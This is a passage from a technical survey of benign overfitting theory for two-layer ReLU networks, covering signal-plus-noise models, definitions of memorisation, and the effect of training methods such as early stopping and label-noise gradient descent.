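Since φ always increases, this is positive exactly when ⟨u₊ − αu₋, x⟩ > ⟨u₋ − αu₊, x⟩, that is, when ⟨u₊ − u₋, x⟩ > 0. The network computes a nonlinear function, but it classifies every input as the linear rule Σᵢ λᵢỹᵢxᵢ does. This holds for any width and any starting weights.

Frei, Vardi and colleagues also prove that the λᵢ are of similar size, so the rule is close to a plain average of the labelled inputs. Their bound allows the λᵢ to differ by a factor of about 1/α², so their theorem for networks requires p to be at most 0.49α². For α = 0.1, that is fewer than one wrong label in 200. For the linear maximum margin classifier, p can be as high as 0.49. The stricter limit is probably an artefact of the proof, because if the inputs were exactly perpendicular and equally long, the equations above would make all the λᵢ equal for any α.

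### From one dimension to many

Kornowski, Yehudai and Shamir (2023), in *From Tempered to Benign Overfitting in ReLU Neural Networks*, removed the signal to isolate the effect of dimension. Their inputs are uniformly distributed and every true label is +1, but a fraction p of the recorded labels is −1. Each neuron in their ReLU networks adds a trained constant, called a bias, to its inner product with the input.

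In one dimension, with inputs between 0 and 1, overfitting is provably tempered. For any network that satisfies the KKT conditions, the error on true labels is between the orders of p⁵ and √p when n is large. For a local minimum of the margin problem, it is of order p. The error cannot vanish at a local minimum because of flipped points that lie between two clean neighbours. The output rises in a straight line from −1 at such a point to +1 at the next point, so the network misclassifies half of that gap. There are about p(1−p)²n such points and the average gap is 1/n, so the error is at least about p(1−p)²/2. For p = 0.1 this is about 4%, and more data does not reduce it, because the number of wrong labels grows as the gaps shrink.

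When the inputs lie on a sphere and their dimension d is at least of order n², up to logarithmic factors, the error can be made as small as desired. This result assumes that the fraction p of flipped labels is below a constant and that the network satisfies the KKT conditions with weights not much longer than the shortest possible. Fitting the (1−p)n clean labels separately would require long weights. Positive biases can fit them all at once, so only the pn flipped labels need separate corrections. A new input is nearly perpendicular to every training input, so the biases determine its predicted label.

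The biases are essential here. Without them, a two-neuron network that fits even one wrong label has an error of at least 1/2, and a network of width m has an error of at least 1/2^m. But in the signal-plus-noise model with two balanced classes, the signal can separate the classes without a bias. Consistent with this, *Benign Overfitting in Linear Classifiers with a Bias Term* (2025) found that adding a bias to the maximum margin classifier leaves the threshold unchanged when the noise is isotropic.

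Kornowski and colleagues trained networks on 500 and 2,000 points to study the range between low and high dimension. As d increased relative to n, the error on true labels fell gradually from roughly proportional to p to nearly zero, although it stayed well above zero for p close to 1/2. Networks with 50 and 3,000 neurons gave almost the same results. Few theoretical results cover intermediate dimensions, but *Provable Tempered Overfitting of Minimal Nets and Typical Nets* (2024) proves tempered overfitting for deep networks with binary weights, without requiring very high or very low dimension.

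Benign overfitting can happen even in low dimension. Park, Blöbaum and Kasiviswanathan (2025), in *Benign Overfitting of Two-Layer ReLU Networks in Fixed Dimension through Localized Initialization*, proved it for regression in any fixed dimension of at least 2. Most neurons in their network start out active only on a tiny cap of the sphere, and the caps shrink as n grows. These neurons fit the errors in the labels with spikes so narrow that a new input rarely falls on one, while the remaining neurons learn the underlying function. The result depends on this initialisation and on the kernel regime.

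### Classes of other shapes

Frei, Vardi and colleagues also studied data with k nearly perpendicular clusters, each with its own label. Each cluster has only about n/k examples, so its signal contributes about (n/k)·‖μ‖², compared with about σ²√(nd) from the stored noise. Squaring the ratio gives n‖μ‖⁴/(k²σ⁴d), which is the exponent in their bound, up to a constant. A linear rule can still separate these clusters.

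No linear rule can separate XOR data. In *Benign Overfitting in Two-Layer ReLU Convolutional Neural Networks for XOR Data* (Meng, Zou and Cao, 2023), the signal patch is u or −u for class +1 and v or −v for class −1, with equal probability. Since x and −x are equally likely and have the same label, every linear rule is wrong half the time.

A two-layer ReLU network still learns these data when u and v are perpendicular or not too closely aligned. The threshold between benign and harmful overfitting is the one Kou and colleagues found for a single signal, with ‖μ‖ now the common length of u and v. A neuron that supports class +1 learns u if its initial inner product with u is positive, and −u if it is negative. Each of the four signals appears in about a quarter of the examples, which changes the threshold only by a constant factor.

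If u and v are not perpendicular, the examples of one class interfere with learning the other class's signal. The proof shows that no example has more than about twice the influence of any other, so learning succeeds if the cosine of the angle between u and v is below 1/2. In simulations with a cosine of 0.8, test accuracy still depended on n‖μ‖⁴/(σ⁴d), which suggests that the limit of 1/2 is an artefact of the proof.

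Meng and colleagues prove a separate theorem for cosines close to 1, in which the threshold does not depend on n. This is because the starting weights are larger. They contribute about nm/√d on a new noise patch, while the learned signal contributes about n·SNR², so n cancels in the ratio.

*Benign Overfitting and Grokking in ReLU Networks for XOR Cluster Data* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) analyses the additive version, with clusters at ±μ₁ for one class and ±μ₂ for the other. The paper proves that after one step of gradient descent, the network fits every label, including the flipped ones, but classifies new data no better than chance.

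The starting weights are so small that after the first step each neuron is roughly a multiple of the sum of the inputs that activated it, each multiplied by its label. Averaging over many neurons makes the network behave like the linear rule Σᵢ ỹᵢxᵢ. This rule fits nearly orthogonal training data, but the signals from opposite clusters largely cancel in the sum.

Over the following steps, the neurons specialise. A neuron that supports the first class keeps moving towards μ₁ if it happened to start out active on more examples near μ₁ than near −μ₁. Neurons that support the other class align with μ₁ much more slowly. After about n^0.01 steps, up to constants, the error on true labels is at most exp(−c·n^2.01), and the network still fits every training label. Researchers call this delayed generalisation grokking. Several earlier explanations relied on weight decay, a penalty on large weights,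 but Xu and colleagues don't use it.

The guarantee covers only the first √n steps, because the proof requires the examples to have almost equal influence. The conditions on the signal also imply that the dimension d is at least of order n⁵, which is ten billion for n = 100.

### Comparing the thresholds

The table omits constants and logarithms, and "≪" means smaller by a large enough constant factor. Labels may be flipped except where noted.

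| Work | Data | Activation, loss | Dimension d, at least | Few errors on new data | Harmful overfitting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cao, Chen and colleagues | Patch, clean labels | ReLU to the power q > 2, logistic | m²n⁴ | n·SNR^q ≫ 1 | n·SNR^q ≪ 1 (high test loss) |
| Huang and colleagues | Patch, clean labels | Squared ReLU, logistic | n² | Not given | n·SNR² ≪ 1 |
| Frei, Chatterji and Bartlett | Additive | Smoothed leaky ReLU, logistic | n² | 1/√(nd) ≪ SNR² ≪ 1/n | Not given |
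| Kou and colleagues | Patch | ReLU, logistic | n² | 1/√(nd) ≪ SNR² ≪ 1/n | SNR² ≪ 1/√(nd) |
| George and colleagues | Additive | ReLU, hinge | n² | 1/√d ≪ SNR² ≪ 1/n | SNR² ≪ 1/√(nd) |
| The same, flipped labels unfitted | Additive | ReLU, hinge | 1/SNR⁴ | SNR² between 1/n and 1/(pn) | Does not apply |
| Karhadkar and colleagues | Additive | Leaky ReLU, hinge | n | SNR² ≫ 1/(pn) | SNR² ≪ 1/d |
| Frei, Vardi and colleagues | Additive, k clusters | Leaky ReLU, logistic | n² | k/√(nd) ≪ SNR² ≪ 1/n | Not given |
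| Kornowski and colleagues | Uniform inputs, no signal | ReLU with biases, logistic | n² | Any p below a constant | Tempered for d = 1 |
| Meng and colleagues | Patch, XOR, cosine below 1/2 | ReLU, logistic | n² | 1/√(nd) ≪ SNR² ≪ 1/n | SNR² ≪ 1/√(nd) |
| The same, cosine near 1 | Patch, XOR | ReLU, logistic | n⁶m⁸ for few errors | m/((1 − cosine)·√d) ≪ SNR² ≪ 1/(nm)³ | SNR² ≪ √(m/d) |
| Xu and colleagues | Additive, XOR | ReLU, logistic | n⁵ | n^0.51/√d ≪ SNR² ≪ 1/n², later in training | Same range, after one step |

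The formulas for dimension n and dimension n² agree up to constants when d is a fixed multiple of n, because 1/√(nd), 1/d and, for fixed p, 1/(pn) are then all of order 1/n. The exponents in the error bounds also agree up to constants. In the logistic-loss theorems the exponent is n·d·SNR⁴ up to constants, which equals d/n when SNR² = 1/n. In the bound of Karhadkar and colleagues it is d/(pn), which is of the same order for fixed p. The agreement is only between formulas, because the theorems that rely on near-orthogonality do not hold for such small d.

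At larger d, the boundaries for harmful and benign overfitting separate. With n = 100, d = 1,000,000 and p = 0.1, and all constants again set to 1, Karhadkar and colleagues prove harmful overfitting only for SNR² below 0.000001 and benign overfitting only above 0.1. In the other theorems, the boundary is at 0.0001. The gap is wide because the proof uses only the length of the weights. When n·SNR² is small, a rule that ignores the signal is almost as short as the shortest one, so you can't tell from the length whether the network has learned the signal.

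George and colleagues need SNR² to exceed 1/√d instead of 1/√(nd) for a similar reason. Their proof adds the overlaps between a new noise vector and all the stored ones as if they had the same sign, although they mostly cancel. The strict conditions of Xu and colleagues probably also result largely from their proof, since their error bound has nearly the same exponent as the others.

Other differences come from the networks. George et al. and Karhadkar et al. use the same loss and nearly the same data, but only the ReLU can completely stop responding to a flipped example. The powers of SNR in the first two rows come from activations that make neurons learn faster as their inputs grow.

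The requirement that d exceed n² seems to be mostly an artifact of the proofs. For linear classifiers, Wang and Thrampoulidis already covered SNR² below 1/n with d of order n log n. But none of the theorems in the table establishes benign overfitting for networks that fit flipped labels when the signal is this weak and d is between n and n².

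## What does it mean, in this model, to memorise a training point?

Researchers often describe these theorems as results about memorisation, but the word has at least four meanings:

- The network fits the point's recorded label.
- The network has a large noise coefficient ρ for the point.
- The network predicts the recorded label only if the point is in the training set.
- The trained network contains information about the recorded label, which may or may not affect its predictions on new inputs.

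Fitting a label implies very little by itself. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, points out that any learning algorithm can be modified to fit all of its training data, or to get all of it wrong, with almost no effect on its accuracy on new data. The modification only has to override predictions at the exact training inputs, and a new input almost never matches one of these when the data is continuous and high-dimensional.

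Cao et al. and Kou et al. both call ρ the "degree of noise memorization". A network can fit a label without memorising the point in this sense, as in the clean-label theorem for strong signals, where every ρ stays tiny.

### Leave-one-out memorisation

Feldman defined memorisation by what happens when a point is missing. The score of example i, with input xᵢ and recorded label ỹᵢ, is

mem(i) = P(a network trained on all n examples predicts ỹᵢ at xᵢ) − P(a network trained without example i predicts ỹᵢ at xᵢ).

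The probabilities are over the randomness of training, such as the starting weights. Feldman counts a label as memorised if the score exceeds a fixed constant such as 0.5.

Averaged over training points and datasets, the first probability is the training accuracy. The second is the accuracy on new data after training on n − 1 examples, because a removed point is a new example to that network. The average score therefore equals test error minus training error, apart from the negligible effect of training on one fewer example.

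Computing the scores directly would take millions of training runs for a dataset of 50,000 examples. In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020), Feldman and Zhang instead trained a few thousand networks, each on a random 70% of the data. For each example, they compared the networks trained on it with the rest. About 32% of the training images in ImageNet scored at least 0.3. The high-scoring images were a mixture of atypical and mislabelled ones, while low-scoring images looked much more typical. *Anatomy of a failure* (2026) applies the same formula to scientific images, but estimates scores only for the hardest 5% of training examples to save computation.

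Feldman's score stays high after the network has fitted an example's label, but other leave-one-out measures can fade. *Fisher Rank Inflation* (Bathula and Joshi, 2026) measures how much removing an example reduces the diversity of the training gradients in the last layer. When this diversity peaked, between 69% and 96% of the 100 highest-scoring examples had artificially corrupted labels. The signal fades once the network has fitted those labels, so it detects memorisation while it is happening.

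### One correct point and one flipped point

Kou and colleagues show that the noise coefficients of different examples stay close to one another and that γ stays of order SNR² times their sum. The following calculation is original but relies on both results. It uses the earlier example, with n = 50, d = 10,000, σ = 1 and ‖μ‖ = 8, and assumes that five of the 50 labels are flipped and that the noise is perpendicular to μ. It also sets every constant and every ρ to 1.

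Each correctly labelled example adds SNR² = 64/10,000 = 0.0064 to the signal coefficient, and each flipped one subtracts the same amount. With 45 correct and five flipped examples,

γ = (45 − 5) × 0.0064 ≈ 0.26.

This is slightly below the earlier figure of 0.32, which ignored the flipped labels.

The total in favour of the recorded label is therefore 1 + 0.26 = 1.26 on a correctly labelled training point and 1 − 0.26 = 0.74 on one with a flipped label. The stored noise of the other examples typically changes this total by only 0.07, so the network fits the recorded label in both cases.

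If we remove the flipped point and retrain, its noise coefficient disappears, and the others barely change because the noise vectors are nearly orthogonal. The remaining 45 correct and four flipped examples give a signal of 41 × 0.0064 ≈ 0.26 towards the point's true label. The network would predict the recorded label only if the stored noise outweighed this signal, which takes a fluctuation of about 3.7 standard deviations and has a probability of about 0.01%. The flipped point's score is therefore about 1 − 0.0001 = 0.9999.

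Removing the correctly labelled point instead leaves a signal of 39 × 0.0064 ≈ 0.25 towards its recorded label, which is also its true label. The network then misclassifies it with a probability of about 0.02%, so the score is about 1 − 0.9998 = 0.0002.

These probabilities are averages over draws of the noise vectors. In any one dataset, nearly every correctly labelled point would score almost exactly 0, and nearly every point with a flipped label would score almost exactly 1.

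The correctly labelled point has a leave-one-out score near zero, even though its noise coefficient is about four times the signal coefficient. The noise coefficient describes how the network fits the point, and here the point's own noise supplies most of the output. But the score depends on whether the network could have predicted the label without training on the point, and the signal alone would have been enough for that.

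More generally, suppose that a network fits all its training labels and gets the true label of a new example wrong with probability e. Correctly labelled points then have an average score of e, and flipped points have an average score of 1 − e. When ‖μ‖ = 2, overfitting is harmful and e is about 0.41, so the averages are about 0.41 and 0.59. The average score of flipped points is highest when overfitting is benign, because a network trained on the other points then usually predicts the true label.

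### When the score misses a memorised point

The leave-one-out score can be low for a memorised point if the training set contains a near-copy of it. Suppose the flipped point appears twice, with the same noise vector and the same wrong label. If we remove one copy, the network still fits the other through their shared noise, so it also predicts the wrong label for the removed copy. The score is then near 0, whereas it would be near 1 if the point appeared only once.

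Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026) make the same objection about similar images in *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, arguing that Feldman's score measures generalisation from the other training examples. They instead assign each training image a random label and train an extra output layer to predict it from the network's internal features. This layer does not influence the rest of the network, so its accuracy on an image indicates how much image-specific information the features contain.

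On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small photographs, the two measures were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.08). Unreliable measurement doesn't explain this, since repeated estimates of random-label accuracy correlated at about 0.9. Random-label accuracy is not the same as ρ, but the two-point calculation shows how such a result can arise. Both points have the same noise coefficient, but their leave-one-out scores are at opposite ends of the scale.

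### Stored and expressed information

*What Interpolators Store and What They Express* (Nikolaou, 2026) distinguishes the information a trained model contains about its training labels from the information its predictions on new inputs contain about its training sample. Both are measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss.

Stored information is the reduction in uncertainty about the training labels that comes from having the trained model, for someone who already knows the training inputs. If each label is flipped with probability p, that person starts with an uncertainty of

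H = −p·log₂p − (1 − p)·log₂(1 − p)

bits per label, assuming that the input determines the true label. An interpolating model removes all of it, since running the model on the training inputs returns every recorded label. Every interpolating model therefore stores exactly nH bits. For p = 0.1 and n = 50, this is 50 × 0.469, or about 23 bits, whether the signal has length 8 or length 2.

We can divide this total among the labels by how surprising each one is. A correct label has probability 0.9 and contributes −log₂0.9 ≈ 0.15 bits, while a flipped label contributes −log₂0.1 ≈ 3.32 bits.

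| | Correct point | Flipped point |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recorded label fitted? | Yes | Yes |
| Noise coefficient ρ | 1 | 1 |
| Leave-one-out score | 0.0002 | 0.9999 |
| Stored label information | 0.15 bits | 3.32 bits |

Expressed information is defined for new inputs, so it has no separate value for each training point. To measure it at a new input x, we draw many fresh training sets and train a network on each. The expressed information V(x) is the entropy of the networks' predictions at x. It is zero if every network makes the same prediction, and one bit if they predict the two classes equally often.

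If every training set again has five flipped labels and ‖μ‖ = 8, about 0.015% of the networks would predict the wrong class at a typical new input, so V ≈ 0.002 bits. With ‖μ‖ = 2, about 41% would, so V ≈ 0.98 bits. The networks store the same amount of label information in both cases, but the training sample affects new predictions far more when ‖μ‖ = 2.

A rule can express more information than it stores, so Nikolaou's description of expressed information as the part of the stored information that shows up at test time can't be right in general. One counterexample is the rule that sums the noise vectors, each multiplied by its label, when it is trained on clean patch data. The inputs already determine the labels, so the rule stores zero bits by this definition. But its prediction at a new input is equally likely to be either class, so it expresses a full bit. That bit comes from the random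 noise vectors in the training set and involves no wrong labels.

### A learner that stores every label and almost never uses one

Nikolaou constructed the memorise-and-smooth learner to show that maximum storage can coexist with almost no expression. The learner keeps the whole training set in a look-up table. If an input is in the table, it returns the recorded label, even if it is wrong. For any other input, it takes a majority vote among the training examples that share the input's informative feature.

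In the test task, the informative feature has eight values, four for each class, and each input also contains 16 irrelevant random bits. Labels are wrong with probability 0.2 for half of the feature values and 0.1 for the rest, so the Bayes error is 0.15. With n = 4,096, a model that fits every label stores about 2,437 bits. Nikolaou compared several learners, all with a training error of about 0.001:

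| Learner | Expressed information, bits | Test error above the Bayes error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Memorise-and-smooth | 0.007 | 0.001 |
| Random forest | 0.045 | 0.005 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.406 | 0.064 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.642 | 0.125 |
| Full-depth decision tree | 0.660 | 0.131 |

There are 524,288 possible inputs, so fewer than 0.8% of new inputs match an entry in the table. Using the stored label for those inputs raises their error by about 0.10 on average, which raises the overall error by about 0.0008, close to the reported 0.001. All other predictions come from votes among roughly 512 examples, where a few wrong labels don't change the result. The nearest-neighbour rule stores just as much but applies the wrong labels to new inputs.

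In the signal-plus-noise network, the noise coefficients correspond to the look-up table and the signal coefficient to the vote. The two are less cleanly separated here, because the stored noise adds a small random amount to the output on every new input.

The memorise-and-smooth learner shows only that such behaviour is possible, since its designer specified which feature matters. Nikolaou also trained an ordinary neural network with 512 hidden units to interpolation on the same task. As n grew from 256 to 4,096, its expressed information rose from 0.35 to 0.47 bits and its excess over the Bayes error from 0.051 to 0.075. This task has far fewer input dimensions than training examples, so the theorems on benign overfitting do not apply.

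### Which meanings matter for test error

Expressed information is the most closely linked to test error. Nikolaou proves that for two classes, when the most common prediction at each input is correct, the error above the Bayes error depends only on how often networks differ from that prediction. With a constant flip probability p, this excess error is (1 − 2p) times the probability of differing. The most common prediction must be correct for this to hold, because a network that always predicts +1 has no expressed information and still gets half of the true labels wrong.

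The average leave-one-out score also tracks test error, including the unavoidable error from flipped labels. With ‖μ‖ = 8, the average is 0.9 × 0.0002 + 0.1 × 0.9999, or about 0.10, which is the flip probability. With ‖μ‖ = 2, it is about 0.43. A high score indicates a problem only when the point is correctly labelled.

We can't tell good interpolating networks from bad ones by whether they fit or store their training points. Evidence from real images can have a similar limitation. In *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, Baygorrea and Gomes (2026) trained networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with some labels corrupted. They measured how much information the predictions contained about the corrupted labels beyond what the true class provides. On the training set, this rose with the share of corrupted labels that the network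 had fitted, while on held-out images it stayed near zero. But they drew the held-out images' corrupted labels after training, independently of everything except the true class. No network's predictions could contain extra information about those labels, so the value would be near zero under harmful overfitting too.

### Which meanings matter for privacy

Privacy depends on what an outsider can learn about the training data, so the stored information and the noise coefficients both matter even when predictions on new examples are excellent. In the n = 50 example, the output is about 1.26 on a correct training point and about 0.26 on a new example, with typical fluctuations of only 0.07. Anyone who can see the size of the output can therefore use a membership inference attack to tell that the correct point was in the training set, even though its leave-one-out score is only 0.0002.

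Feldman links the leave-one-out score to differential privacy, which limits how much changing one training example can alter the probability of any result. If a method protects labels this way, with parameters ε and δ, no example can score above e^ε − 1 + δ, which is about 0.11 for ε = 0.1 and δ = 0. A high score therefore rules out strong privacy. A low score doesn't establish it, because if we changed the correctly labelled point's label to the wrong class, the network would fit that label instead, so its prediction there reveals whichever label was recorded.

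Training points may be harder to identify in real networks than in this model. Becker and colleagues tested whether they could tell which images an ImageNet classifier had been trained on, and were right 64.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A training penalty that sharply reduced accuracy on random labels lowered this figure only to 62.3%.

All four meanings concern labels or how they are fitted. Recovering the training inputs is a separate risk. *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities* (2025) treats data memorisation as a problem that needs its own formal definition.

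### When "noise memorization" misleads

The phrase works well for the clean-label theorems of Cao and colleagues, where a large ρ goes with a poor test loss.

The term "noise memorisation" is misleading when labels are flipped and the activation is a plain ReLU, because readers may take "noise" to mean wrong labels, while correctly labelled points have noise coefficients just as large. Baygorrea and Gomes use the similar phrase "label-noise memorization" for fitting corrupted labels, which in the two-point example would apply only to the flipped point.

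The phrase also suggests harm. *Rethinking Benign Overfitting in Two-Layer Neural Networks* interprets the results of Cao, Kou and their colleagues as showing that memorising data-specific information is harmful. The results do show this below the threshold, but above it, the noise stored in Kou and colleagues' network does hardly any damage, although it never helps.

ρ can be large even when a formal privacy guarantee holds. *Understanding Private Learning From Feature Perspective* (2025) proves that "data noise memorization" can occur under differentially private training, in a theorem that assumes ε is at least 1.

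Feldman argues that learners must memorise the labels of rare examples to reach the best accuracy. This claim and the claim that memorising noise is harmful can both be true, because the first is about leave-one-out scores and the second is about noise coefficients.

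## Which training methods make the network learn the signal rather than the noise?

Several changes to training help, and most work in one of two ways. Early stopping, random label flips and sharpness-aware minimisation limit the noise coefficients ρ while the signal coefficient γ grows. Data augmentation and Mixup help the network learn signals too rare for ordinary gradient descent to pick up. A theorem in the patch model or a close variant supports each method, but each also has a drawback. The case for early stopping is the least settled, because its supporting theorem concerns test error on unusual data.

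### Correct labels first, flipped labels later

Most theorems on fitting flipped labels assume that n·SNR² is small, so that each training point's own noise outweighs the signal from the start. Han, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process*, studied ReLU networks on patch data when n·SNR² is of constant order, which makes γ and ρ similar in size. The dimension d is still at least of order n², and a constant fraction of the training labels is flipped. They proved that training then has two stages:

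- By the end of the first stage, after about nm/(ησ²d) steps, γ is larger than every ρ. The network fits all the correctly labelled points and assigns every flipped point to its true class.
- In the second stage, the training loss falls as low as desired. The network still fits the correctly labelled points, but ρ overtakes γ on many flipped points, and the network now predicts their wrong labels.

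A rough calculation shows why the order reverses. Let p = 0.1 and n·SNR² = 2, and set every other constant to 1. At the start, all examples have equal influence, so γ grows (0.9 − 0.1) × 2 = 1.6 times as fast as each ρ. If these rates held until every ρ reached 1, the total in favour of the recorded label would be 1 + 1.6 = 2.6 on a correctly labelled point and 1 − 1.6 = −0.6 on a flipped one.

At that moment the influence gᵢ is about 0.07 for a correctly labelled point and 0.65 for a flipped one. Each flipped point has about nine times the influence, but there are nine times as many correct ones, so the two groups' effects on γ roughly cancel and γ stops growing. Meanwhile, the noise coefficient of each flipped point grows about nine times as fast as that of a correct point and eventually exceeds γ.

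Kou and colleagues could rule out a falling γ because all examples kept similar influence in their setting. That argument fails here, so Han and colleagues show that γ can fall but never reaches zero. As γ falls, the influences of the correctly and incorrectly labelled examples move closer together, and the correctly labelled majority pushes γ up again.

The first stage also justifies small-loss sample selection, a common way of cleaning data. This method keeps the training points with the lowest loss, on the assumption that their labels are probably correct. In the rough calculation, the loss is about 0.07 on correctly labelled points and 1.04 on flipped ones. Han and colleagues prove that a threshold of log 2, or about 0.69, separates the two groups perfectly at the end of the first stage. The loss is log 2 when the network's output is zero, so this result means that the network has fitted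 all the correct labels and none of the flipped ones.

The selection has to happen at the right time, but the formula for that time contains quantities that are unknown for real data. Han and colleagues suggest stopping when validation accuracy is highest.

They also trained a VGG network, a standard convolutional architecture, on the airplane and automobile classes of CIFAR-10 with 20% of the labels flipped. Accuracy on the flipped images first dropped and then climbed to 100%, as the theory predicts. SHAP, which estimates how much each pixel contributes to a prediction, highlighted wings and car outlines at epochs 1 and 41 (an epoch is one pass through the training data) and scattered parts of the background at epochs 81 and 121. Throughout training, test accuracy stayed below that of a network trained on clean labels. That comparison measures the effect of wrong labels, not the effect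 of training for too long.

### Does fitting the flipped labels do harm?

According to Han and colleagues, the test error is at most exp(−d/(Cn)), for some constant C, if training stops after the first stage, but at least half the flip probability once the training loss has converged. This appears to contradict the results on benign overfitting, in which networks fit every flipped label with almost no increase in test error.

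The difference comes from how the test data are built. Han and colleagues make the noise patch of each test input by adding fresh noise to a randomly chosen training noise vector. They intend this to imitate backgrounds that appear in both training and test images but are unrelated to the label. If p = 0.1, about 10% of test inputs contain the noise of a training point with a flipped label, and that noise activates the stored wrong label. In half of these cases the stored label is also wrong for the test input, which gives an error of about 5%.

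The simulations used n = 100, d = 2,000, ‖μ‖ = 20, σ = 1 and p = 0.1, so n·SNR² = 20. If the network behaved like the shortest linear rule that gives every training point a margin of 1, the signal would contribute 0.76, and a point with a flipped label would need 1.76 from its own noise to reach that margin. On a test input with fresh noise, the stored noise would typically contribute about 0.13, so the signal would nearly always determine the prediction. On a test input that reuses a flipped point's noise, the noise would contribute 1.76 and outweigh the signal.

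In this model, fitting flipped labels therefore does almost no harm unless the training noise recurs in the test data. For photographs, the harm would depend on how often test images share incidental details with mislabelled training images.

### When stopping early brings no benefit

Newer evidence further weakens the case for early stopping. In *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026) trained several kinds of network on 7,000 CIFAR-10 images: 2,800 correctly labelled cats, 2,800 correctly labelled dogs, and 1,400 automobiles, each randomly labelled as a cat or dog. In small or shallow networks, test error on new cats and dogs eventually rose as the network fitted the automobiles. In larger, deeper convolutional networks it hardly rose, and it was lowest after the network had fitted every random label. The same pattern appeared with other loss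 functions and training schedules, and when the randomly labelled images were cats and dogs instead of automobiles.

They then found a solvable case with the same behaviour, using a kernel method. A kernel method predicts a label from the training labels, weighted according to a fixed measure of similarity between inputs. In their data, the true label is the sign of a linear function of the input, and some labels are replaced by coin flips. A coin flip gives the wrong label half the time, so replacing 20% of the labels corresponds to p = 0.1. The number of examples and the input dimension grow together at a fixed ratio.

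In this limit, the similarity measure effectively has two parts. A linear part of strength A lets the method learn the shared rule. The rest, of strength B, links each training input only to itself. It plays the same role as a training point's own noise in the signal-plus-noise model, since it can fit one label with hardly any effect on new inputs. What happens late in training depends on whether A/B is above or below

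1 / (π/(2(1 − 2p)²) − 1).

- Above this value, test error reaches its minimum at a finite time and then rises, so stopping early helps.
- Below it, test error falls until the method has fitted every label, but the final error is higher than the best kernel achieves.
- Exactly at this value, fitting every label gives the lowest test error of any kernel in the family at any time.

The critical ratio is about 1.07 for p = 0.05 and 0.69 for p = 0.1. It falls as labels become less reliable, because a larger individual part is needed to absorb the errors. If B is too small, the linear part has to shift towards the wrong labels, which changes predictions everywhere. The ratio of n to d changes how much stopping can help, but not the critical ratio. For a kernel with A/B of about 0.53, stopping helps only when p exceeds about 0.13, and the gains that Boncoraglio and Zdeborová mark on their map of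 this case are only 0.1 to 0.4 percentage points.

Boncoraglio and Zdeborová point out that earlier theory for shallow networks, including that of Han and colleagues, reached the opposite conclusion. Their own theory rules out the claim that wrong labels always make early stopping worthwhile. It doesn't explain how a deep network reaches a favourable balance between the two parts, because a kernel's features are fixed before training.

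### Flipping labels at random during training

Early stopping can only help if the network learns the signal first. When the signal is too weak for this, ordinary gradient descent fits the noise first, and there is no good time to stop. Huang and colleagues studied this case for the squared ReLU on clean patch data, where ordinary gradient descent has a test error of at least 0.24 if the SNR is below the order of 1/√n.

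The proposed remedy is label-noise gradient descent, where "noise" means deliberately flipped labels. At every step, the algorithm flips each training label with a small probability r, takes one gradient step, and restores the labels. The flips are independent from one step to the next, so no example keeps a wrong label for long.

To see how this limits ρ, consider an example that the network fits through its own noise, with output z in favour of the correct label. On an ordinary step the example raises ρ with strength 1/(1 + exp(z)). On a step with a flipped label it lowers ρ with strength 1/(1 + exp(−z)), which is exp(z) times as large. The two balance on average when

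z = log((1 − r)/r),

which is about 2.2 for r = 0.1. Above that output, the occasional large pushes downwards outweigh the frequent small ones upwards, and ρ stops growing.

γ continues to grow because of random fluctuations. The averages can't explain this growth, because the average push on γ also vanishes once every example is at this balance. With a squared ReLU, each step multiplies a neuron's alignment with a noise vector by a factor slightly above or below 1. A rise of 10% followed by a fall of 10% leaves 99% of the original value, so the upward pushes must be somewhat stronger on average than the downward ones for the alignment to stay level. γ receives the same surplus, but averaged over all n examples, so it fluctuates far less and grows.

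This calculation is simpler than the published proof. It also suggests that the benefit shrinks when the steps are very short, whereas the theorem sets only an upper limit on the learning rate. Huang and colleagues treat each example's noise coefficients as a random process that does not tend, on average, to rise above a certain level. They then use Azuma's inequality, which bounds how far such a process can drift, to show that the coefficients stay below a constant with high probability. Meanwhile, γ grows exponentially until it is large enough for the network to classify new examples.

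The resulting test error is at most 2exp(−Cd/n²) for some constant C. The theorem explicitly requires the dimension d to be at least of order n². But it also requires the starting scale σ₀ to be at least of order n/(σd^(3/4)) and at most of order 1/(σ√d), which is possible only if d is at least of order n⁴, up to logarithms.

The training loss never approaches zero under this method. In the simulation where ordinary gradient descent had fitted the noise, random flips with r = 0.1 kept the loss oscillating around 0.5 while test accuracy rose steadily. Huang and colleagues find that the method takes longer than ordinary gradient descent takes to fit the data, by a factor of roughly 1/(n·SNR²), though each step requires about the same amount of computation. Their theorem assumes that all the original labels are correct, so it does not cover datasets that already contain wrong ones.

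Huang and colleagues also trained VGG-16, a 16-layer network, on part of CIFAR-10 after adding random variation to the fine detail of the images. Randomly flipping labels improved test accuracy, and the improvement grew as they added more variation. This matches the theory's prediction that flipping labels matters most when the SNR is low.

### Switching off the neurons that fit noise

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) searches for weights at which the loss stays low even if the weights change slightly. At each step, the algorithm first moves the weights a distance τ in the direction that raises the loss fastest. It calculates the gradient there, then uses that gradient to update the original weights.

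Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Why Does Sharpness-Aware Minimization Generalize Better Than SGD?*, showed how the temporary move affects ReLU neurons on patch data. If a neuron supports an example's recorded label and is active on the example's noise vector ξ, the move raises the loss by shifting the neuron's weights away from ξ. When τ is the right size, the weights' inner product with ξ becomes negative, so the ReLU has zero slope when the algorithm calculates the gradient. The example therefore does not change ρ at that step.

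If a neuron's inner product with ξ starts out negative, the neuron is inactive, but the temporary move may activate it, and one step can then raise ρ slightly. Once the neuron is active at its actual weights, the next temporary move deactivates it. ρ therefore stays below a constant, whereas the corresponding bound for ordinary training grows with log d. The signal coefficient still reaches a constant size.

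After this phase, the algorithm switches to stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which calculates each step from a small random batch of examples. The network then fits the training set, including the flipped labels, and its test error stays close to p. The noise coefficients grow in this second phase, but γ has already grown in the first.

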